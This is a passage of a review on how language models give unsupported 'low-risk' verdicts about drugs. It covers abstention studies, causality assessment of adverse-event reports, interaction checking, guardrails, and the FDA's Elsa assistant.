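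The results were more worrying when the models received only insufficient text, because all of them often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The larger models were right 35 to 62 percent of the time, mainly because they had learned the answer in training, but sometimes because yes-or-no questions are easy to guess. A model that always answered "low-risk" would also look successful without relying on evidence.

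Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on 2026 models, but newer studies cover parts of it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) gave 12 models questions with passages that named the right people or things but lacked the fact in question. Despite an explicit instruction to abstain, the models answered 40.0 to 99.3 percent of these questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested GPT-4o again, this time on legal questions. The model abstained on 14.9 percent of questions when given no documents and 13.4 percent when given complete ones. Qwen3-32B correctly abstained on 54 percent when given only part of the relevant law.

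The liver-injury study seems to show the opposite. DeepSeek and Qwen abstained substantially more on drugs without direct evidence when they had abstracts than when they answered from memory, even when the prompt did not classify the abstracts. Part of the contradiction arises because Gemini and Claude abstained so often without documents that their rates could drop a lot, whereas DeepSeek and Qwen started much lower. The liver-injury rates also exclude drugs with direct evidence in their packets, for which abstention should fall.

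The instructions probably matter too. Joren and colleagues used a basic prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Shi and colleagues told the models to answer only from the packet and gave them a flag for abstaining. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes an experiment with small models in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. In a similar study, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), misleading passages contain a plausible wrong answer in place of the right one. A passage may show no sign of the change, so a model might detect it only by comparing the passage with its prior knowledge, and an instruction to use only the packet forbids that comparison.

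Telling models to stay faithful to the supplied text can also reduce the share of correct answers. In one condition of *MisleadQA* (2026), this instruction lowered correct answers from 98.7 to 91.3 percent, while abstentions rose only from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

Some gaps are also easier to detect than others. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), models correctly refused 95.0 percent of questions that came with random passages, but 81.9 percent across all the unanswerable sets, which included passages chosen for their similarity to the question. The liver abstracts were not random, but the answer form included "uncertain" as a risk category, which may have encouraged abstention. A question that asks for a name or a date instead encourages the model to find one.

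Background detail in a question can make a model less likely to abstain when it should. The questions in *DeclineCraft* (2026) open with a short scenario, and when the researchers removed it, correct abstention rose from 50.9 to 57.4 percent. For 71.3 percent of the unanswerable questions, the search had returned a passage that the scenario was based on. If a pharmacist describes a patient with diabetes before asking about a drug's effect on the liver, the search may return good pages about diabetes, and the model may treat them as an answer.

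The models in the liver-injury study are also about two years newer than the ones Joren and colleagues tested, so they may be better at this. Running the 2026 models on the same liver packets with and without an instruction to abstain would show how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

### Checks outside the prompt

Telling a model to use only the supplied evidence does not correct errors or gaps in that evidence, so a drug-information tool also needs other checks, including some on retrieval. *SURE-RAG* (2026) describes a system that compares a draft answer with the retrieved passages, decides whether they support it, refute it or are insufficient, and then answers or abstains. The method in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tests the passages before an answer is drafted. It checks whether they cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether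 a small language model judges them sufficient as a set. No single signal worked on every dataset.

Both methods examine only what the search returned, so neither would detect a failed search like those in the liver-injury study, where the packets held direct evidence for only 64.3 percent of the drugs known to have it. A hospital could test its own tool's search by running it on drugs with known case reports and counting how many of the reports it finds.

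A program can also check the sources by fetching each PubMed record again by its identifier and comparing it with the supplied text, which would expose a swapped drug name like those in MedCounterFact. It can look for a retraction notice and confirm that the record and the question are about the same drug. These checks would miss a false paper that nobody has retracted. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) rightly separates the reliability of the sources from whether the evidence is sufficient and whether it conflicts. But its reliability score rises when passages are relevant and support an answer, and falls when they disagree, so several false passages that agreed with one another could score well.

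The tool must also compare the packet with known hazards. If the packet suggests that a drug is low-risk but the product label warns of liver failure, the tool should show both to the pharmacist and withhold a verdict. Asking more models is a poor substitute for this check. When Wind and colleagues combined models in groups of three, all three gave the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9 percent of questions when answering from memory and 6.5 percent when using standard retrieval.

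Each check will also block some good answers, and models may already abstain too much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had an over-abstention rate of 25.9 percent on questions for which it had enough information. Joren and colleagues tried a gentler approach, which combined a judgment of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence and abstained only when the combined score was poor. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10 percent. A hospital could set the cut-off according to how serious a wrong answer would be.

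Such a tool could make limited use of the model's background knowledge. The prompt could allow the model to use it to question the packet or add a warning, clearly marked as coming from memory, but never to call a drug safer than the packet supports. The model would then comment on a toaster trial, and the pharmacist could still trace every reassurance to a source. There would be some extra false alarms, because the model could not use what it knows to tone down a warning based on one case report. The arrangement would also help little with a drug that went on sale eight months ago, because neither the model nor the product label is likely to contain much to contradict a false record.

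## Unsupported reassurance in pharmacovigilance and regulatory review

A pharmacist who doubts a chatbot's answer can check other sources. Regulators, however, have far more reports and documents than they can read closely, so they often rely on summaries or priority ratings to decide which ones to examine. If a model wrongly rates a drug or report "low-risk", reviewers may see no reason to check it.

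### How regulators record what is unknown

A company that applies to sell a new medicine in the European Union must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists important identified risks, important potential risks and missing information. Missing information means a gap in knowledge about the drug's safety in a particular use or group of patients, such as people who take it for years. For each entry, the company describes how it will learn more or protect patients, for example by running a study after approval.

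Suppose that a drug's trials excluded people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), but doctors will probably prescribe it to them. The drug's risk management plan lists cirrhosis under missing information, and the company agrees to follow 500 such patients and report in three years. If a model helping to draft the plan instead summarises the gap as "low risk in cirrhosis", the entry disappears, along with the reason for the study, because the plan has no list of low risks. An assessor who asks about cirrhosis three years later will find no results and no record that the evidence was missing.

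Regulators don't list every gap in the safety data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises that a lack of data on a group of patients is not enough by itself to list it as a gap, and that there should also be a scientific reason to think the drug's safety might differ for them. An assessor can therefore leave a gap off the list, but she needs an argument about how the drug works, which an empty search result doesn't provide.

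Many pharmacovigilance centres assess individual reports of harm with a system from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, known as WHO-UMC. Four of its categories rate how likely the drug is to have caused the harm: certain, probable, possible and unlikely. The other two are for reports with inadequate information. "Conditional" means a proper assessment needs more data, which may still arrive. "Unassessable" means the information is insufficient or contradictory and nobody can complete it. A "conditional" rating gives someone a reason to write to the doctor who sent the report, whereas an "unlikely" rating does not.

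### One report of jaundice

In an invented case, a doctor reports that a 58-year-old woman developed jaundice five weeks after starting a drug that went on sale eight months ago. A blood test confirmed raised bilirubin, and she stopped taking the drug. The report lists an antibiotic but not when she took it. It includes no hepatitis test results and doesn't record whether the jaundice cleared.

The regulator receives 400 reports that week. A model summarises each one and assigns it a priority, and a reviewer starts with the highest. The priority given to the jaundice report determines how soon the reviewer reads it.

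| Model's verdict | Next step | If the drug caused the injury | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | The reviewer reads the full report that week | She starts looking for similar cases | She loses about half an hour |
| Cannot assess | Someone asks the doctor for the missing details | The reply strengthens the case | The doctor and the regulator each lose some time |
| Low risk | The report goes into the database without follow-up | The case waits until something else draws attention to the drug | Nobody loses anything |

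The model writes: "Low risk. The antibiotic is a plausible cause, and no published cases link this drug to liver injury." The second sentence is accurate, but it doesn't support the first. Some antibiotics do injure the liver, but the report doesn't say when the patient took this one, and the new drug is too new for the lack of published cases to mean much. A reviewer who sees only the summary has no reason to open the report.

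If someone had written to the doctor, she would have replied that the hepatitis tests were negative, the patient had never started the antibiotic, and the jaundice cleared after the patient stopped the new drug. Her reply would change the report's score on the Naranjo scale, a common scoring method for such reports. The scale has ten questions, and an "unknown" answer scores 0.

| Question | Original report | After the doctor's reply |
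|---|---|---|
| Did the injury follow the drug? | Yes, +2 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve after the patient stopped? | Unknown, 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Unknown, 0 | No, +2 |
| Did objective tests confirm it? | Yes, +1 | Yes, +1 |
| The other six questions | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

On the Naranjo scale, a report with no usable answers would total 0, which falls in the "doubtful" category. Missing information could therefore look like reassurance in pharmacovigilance long before language models existed. An experienced assessor knows that a low total can come from an incomplete report, but someone who sees only the word "doubtful" can't tell whether the report was incomplete.

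A report that a model wrongly labels "low risk" stays in the database. Regulators also screen their databases statistically for drugs that have more reports of some harm than expected, and they count reports that nobody has read. But these methods often require at least three reports, and a new drug may take months to reach that number, so close reading matters most before then.

More reports might not correct the mistake. Suppose a model wrongly gives a low rating to 40 percent of reports like this one, and three arrive. If its errors were independent, it would miss all three 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of the time. But the errors probably aren't independent, because "no published cases" will be equally true of the second and third reports. If the model always gave all three the same rating, it would miss them all 40 percent of the time.

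False alarms are easier to correct, because a report rated high goes to someone who can lower the rating. But at half an hour each, 100 false alarms would take 50 hours, more than a reviewer's working week. Reviewers who find nothing in report after report may also start to skim, and could then overlook the jaundice report even if it is rated high.

### Whether models use the categories for missing information

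*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the WHO-UMC system. Three experts judged 337 pairs of a drug and a suspected harm, drawn from 55 cases in the FDA's database of spontaneous reports. Each model then judged every pair five times with several styles of prompt, all of which offered the six WHO-UMC categories.

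The experts called only one pair "unassessable" and none "conditional". Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the experts most often, called that one pair "unassessable" in all five runs. Its published scores imply that it never used either category for the other 336 pairs. The model therefore used "unassessable" correctly, but one pair is far too little evidence to show how it handles missing information in general.

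There was only one because of how the researchers chose the cases. Each case had to include exact start and end dates for every drug and meet other requirements. The researchers found 6,228 additional cases in which the harm had returned after the patient took the drug again, but only 30 met the criteria. The criteria would have excluded the jaundice report because it did not date the antibiotic. The test therefore mostly covers unusually complete reports.

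The results for "possible" are more informative, because experts often choose that category when the evidence is incomplete or another cause could explain the harm. The experts rated 39 pairs "possible", and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 195 answers about them over five runs. It called 54 "possible", 62 "probable" and 79 "unlikely", so it rated the drug's role lower than the experts did in about 41 percent of these answers. Across all pairs, about 11 percent of its "unlikely" answers were for pairs that the experts had put in a higher category.

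Its overall accuracy was 80.4 percent. Always answering "unlikely" would have scored 61 percent, because the experts put 205 of the 337 pairs in that category. The experts disagreed among themselves, so some of the 79 low ratings may be defensible.

Ha and colleagues suggest using models for early triage, with experts carefully reviewing the cases that a model classifies as "possible". But experts would then review only 54 of those 195 answers. The 79 that the model classified as "unlikely" would seem settled, and they are the ones where a real problem is most likely to be missed. It would be safer for experts to check a sample of the "unlikely" cases too.

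In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment*, Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues (2026) had three small medical models apply the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale to 150 case reports. Of these, 52 had no recorded outcome and 127 did not include the patient's weight. Many of the prompts told the models to discuss how missing details affected the assessment. The human experts often answered "unknown", but the models tended to give firm answers regardless of what was missing.

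This is the closest result to the jaundice case, though it is an observation without a published rate. The models were also weak, with at most 8 billion parameters, and some repeated parts of the prompt or strayed from the instructions. We can't infer much about how GPT-5.5 would fill in the Naranjo scale from models that can't follow it reliably. It is also a little puzzling that the two expert assessors agreed on every question in all 150 cases, since Ha's three experts needed two rounds of practice and still disagreed on many pairs.

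### Uncertainties that FDA reviewers had already recorded

In the jaundice case, a model would have to identify a gap itself. Cherla, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Communication of uncertainties about recent cancer drugs in large language models*, tested whether models report gaps that regulators have already published. Of the cancer drugs approved between 2019 and 2022, they chose the ten with the highest US Medicare spending in 2022. In the FDA's review documents, they found 38 uncertainties about the trial evidence for these drugs.

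For nine of the ten drugs, the reviewers had questioned whether the trial results would apply to other patients. They had also noted that some trials may have been biased in how they measured outcomes, and that some had no comparison group because every patient received the drug.

The researchers asked four models how well each drug worked, and then whether anything was uncertain about how well it worked.

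| Model | Uncertainties mentioned unprompted (of 38) | Uncertainties mentioned when asked (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 5 |

The unprompted result is not very surprising, since a short answer to "how well does it work?" can't cover everything in an FDA review, and most doctors would leave out some of it. The omissions in the second column are harder to excuse, because the question asked for exactly this information and the models still left out about five-sixths of it. They mostly listed similar, general uncertainties for every drug. A cautious-sounding sentence such as "long-term effects are still being studied" would not alert a doctor that a trial had no comparison group.

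Some of the omissions may have been reasonable, because later trials could have resolved some of the doubts the FDA recorded at approval before the models answered. The results come from a conference abstract, which doesn't describe a check for this. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Both questions were about benefit, so the study doesn't measure false reassurance about harm.

Publishing an uncertainty may not be enough to get it into a model's answer. A regulator who wants an AI summary to include the open questions from an earlier review will probably have to give the model that review and require it to go through each question.

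### Missed interactions and false alarms

Drug interactions are a clearer test of reassurance and alarm because pharmacists already have databases that grade pairs of drugs. In two of the main databases, C means doctors should monitor the patient, D means they should consider changing the treatment, and X means they should avoid the combination.

In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote 250 lists of four to six drugs, each containing one interacting pair, and asked GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B to find the pair. The models succeeded on 69 to 80 percent of the lists. When they only had to choose which of two drugs interacted with a given drug, they were right 82 to 87 percent of the time.

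Blotske and colleagues conclude that the models missed 24 to 30 percent of the "avoid combination" pairs, but their reported accuracy of 74.3 to 80.5 percent for these pairs would mean that the models missed about 20 to 26 percent. Either rate would be too high for a hospital that relied on the model alone. All three models are small or old by 2026 standards.

The model had to pick a pair from every list in this test, so a miss meant picking the wrong pair, and the model could never call a dangerous list safe. In practice, a pharmacist who is warned about the wrong pair may still be reassured about the dangerous one, because she will assume that the model has checked the whole list. The test included no harmless lists, so it also can't measure false alarms on them.

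*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem. The researchers gave ChatGPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients and asked it to report only interactions in categories D and X. They then compared its 726 alerts with UpToDate, a clinical reference that includes an interaction checker.

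| UpToDate's category | ChatGPT-5's alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 349 | 48% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| C (monitor) | 262 | 36% |
| D (consider changing treatment) | 59 | 8% |
| X (avoid) | 21 | 3% |

Only 80 of ChatGPT-5's 726 alerts concerned interactions that UpToDate also put in category D or X. A doctor would have to read about nine alerts to find one of these, and would get about seven per patient. ChatGPT-5 also missed 25 category D interactions. A doctor might well assume that a model that gives so many warnings has not missed anything serious.

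Some of the 349 alerts may have had a basis, because UpToDate can omit an interaction and the researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two drugs for high blood pressure, as interactions. The request may also have encouraged alarms, because it asked the model to find problems without mentioning that there might be none. The study's separate figures for whole patients are hard to use because they imply that 84 of the 101 patients had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, yet the median patient had none.

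Other studies have found similar false alarms. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety, seven of which concerned interactions and related signals. High sensitivity in those studies often came with many false positives. The liver-injury study found the opposite pattern, so language models can't be described as generally too reassuring or too alarmist about drugs. Asking a model to "identify any potential drug–drug interactions" prompts it to list some, while naming a familiar blood-pressure tablet does little to prompt a warning.

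A database is the sensible tool for checking interactions it already contains, because a program can look up every pair of drugs on a list without missing any recorded interaction. A language model could read the drug names from a doctor's notes beforehand or explain the result afterward, without deciding which pairs are safe.

### Guardrails for case reports

A guardrail is a check outside the model that restricts or flags its output. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) built three guardrails for a model that turned Japanese reports of harm into English summaries. The reports came from the drug company GSK, which funded the work. Experts who read 210 of the model's summaries found errors involving drug names in 59 percent and errors involving the reported harms in 66 percent.

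The strictest guardrail compares the drug names in the original report with those in the summary and flags any name that appears in only one of them. It uses a dictionary to match brand names with generic names. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name that the model had invented. That is a good result for a simple check, but 20 cases are too few to show that it will always work. The guardrail also doesn't reliably catch misspelled names.

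The same check would flag the jaundice summary if it left out the antibiotic, but not if it called the antibiotic the likely cause, because every drug name in that summary is correct and the false reassurance comes from the conclusion. Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't cover some other serious errors, such as misreading what happened when a patient stopped the drug.

The second guardrail screens out documents that don't resemble case reports before the model processes them. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The third highlights words the model was unsure about so that a reviewer can check those first. But average uncertainty was higher in the more accurate summaries, so a reviewer who skipped the summaries with low uncertainty would have missed some of the least accurate ones.

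A similar check could keep summaries from omitting the fact that information is missing. A program would list the important fields that are blank in the original report, such as hepatitis tests and the outcome, and require the summary to state that each is unknown. It would also block a "low" priority while any of those fields was blank. This would apply evidence gating to individual reports, but it would work only if the right fields were chosen as important. If the patient's weight were one of them, the program would have blocked a low priority for at least 127 of Heckmann's 150 reports.

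### Sources, reviewers and a record of abstentions

Reviewers also need to see where a conclusion came from. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each alert to a doctor include the passage it is based on, a simple confidence level and a suggested next step. For regulators, the paper proposes a full audit trail that records the model's version, prompts, cut-offs and every occasion when a person overruled the model.

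Links to sources work better for claims that something happened than for claims that nothing was found. The reviewer can click on "bilirubin was raised" and see the blood test. A claim such as "no published cases" has no passage to link to, so the tool should show what it searched, when, and how many records it found. The reviewer also has to read each cited passage, because a model can overstate real evidence, as Shi and colleagues point out.

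Human review helps most when the reviewer has something to compare with the model's answer. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which pharmacists working with a model were 1.5 times as good at detecting serious harm as pharmacists working alone. But a reviewer who reads only the summary of the jaundice report can't notice that the hepatitis tests are missing. She has to see the original report or at least a list of its blank fields.

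Reviewers also have to see some of the reports that the model rated low. Reading all of them would use up the time the model saves, but a random sample would let reviewers estimate how often those ratings are wrong. If they read 300 low-rated reports and find no mistakes, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 1 percent. That would still allow up to about 200 mistakes a year among 20,000 low-rated reports. The sample should include extra reports about new drugs.

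Abstentions are useful only if someone acts on them. A tool should record the drug, the question, the missing details and the date, and repeat the search when new papers or reports arrive. The record can also reveal patterns that would go unnoticed if the tool had rated each case "low-risk". For example, five abstentions in a month about jaundice and the same new drug would give a reviewer good reason to look at that drug, even if no single report could be assessed.

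The record will be of little use if the model abstains too often, as one model did when a prompt made it check the evidence first. If the model abstains on 350 of the week's 400 reports, reviewers still have most of the reports to work through. A regulator could limit this problem by ranking abstentions according to how serious the reported harm is and whether a letter to the doctor could supply the missing detail.

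### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant that staff can use to summarise reports of harm, compare product labels and review trial plans, as Athni (2026) describes in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*. Elsa first ran on Anthropic's Claude and later moved to Google's Gemini. The FDA released Elsa 4.0 in May 2026 and began connecting it to HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff used to upload documents themselves, but they can now search the agency's data through Elsa.

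Reports of errors appeared soon after Elsa launched. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* summarises a CNN report from July 2025, in which three employees said that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones. One source told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." In *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (2025), Al-Faruque reports that some other employees found it accurate and helpful. These are the impressions of a few people, and they don't give an error rate.

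FDA officials had been more optimistic in June 2025, when they told a conference that Elsa could not invent information if staff used it with a library of documents, according to RAPS's *FDA: If used for document libraries, Elsa cannot hallucinate*. That claim is too strong. Restricting a model to real documents can prevent invented references, but the model can still misread a document or treat a failed search as evidence that no cases exist. The FDA's AI chief later acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*.

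The FDA states that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, its analysis and how staff use its output. This policy is right but hard to carry out fully. Officials said at a 2026 conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. To check whether a summary omits something, a reviewer has to return to the documents, which is much of the work the tool was meant to save.

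She may also have fewer colleagues to help her. Athni notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before it began to rehire some, and warns that such cuts could leave too few people to check Elsa's output. He also worries that reviewers who rarely read the original evidence will get worse at spotting errors. The agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

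None of these accounts traces a regulatory decision about a drug to an error by Elsa. OECD's *FDA's Elsa AI Tool Fabricates Studies, Raising Drug Approval Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes only potential risks to drug safety. The lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring about invented studies, because a reviewer who looks for the reference will notice that it doesn't exist. It is much less reassuring about false "low-risk" summaries, because if a summary leads reviewers not to open a file, the error is unlikely to be discovered or reported.

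### What the official guidance asks for

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about drugs. It is mainly for companies that submit results produced with AI, and it does not set rules for Elsa. The draft advises them to judge the risk of a model by how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. For the agency's own reviews, Morgan Lewis' *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025) explains that human reviewers remain responsible for directing the assistant and verifying its output. Changes in the FDA's leadership have since made it uncertain how quickly its AI plans will proceed, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

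In 2024, the EMA and the heads of Europe's national medicines agencies published principles for their own staff on using language models. They advise staff to protect confidential data, think critically about a model's output and check it against other sources. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which develops international guidance on drug safety, addressed pharmacovigilance specifically in 2025. Its working group on AI recommends stricter human oversight as the risk increases.

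A regulator can use the FDA draft's two questions to decide how strict that oversight should be, even for tools the draft doesn't cover. A model that only translates the jaundice report has little influence if the reviewer also reads the original, but one that sets the report's priority has much more, because its rating may determine whether anyone reads the report. By that standard, the regulator should test the priority rating more thoroughly than the translation, and "low" ratings more thoroughly than "high" ones.
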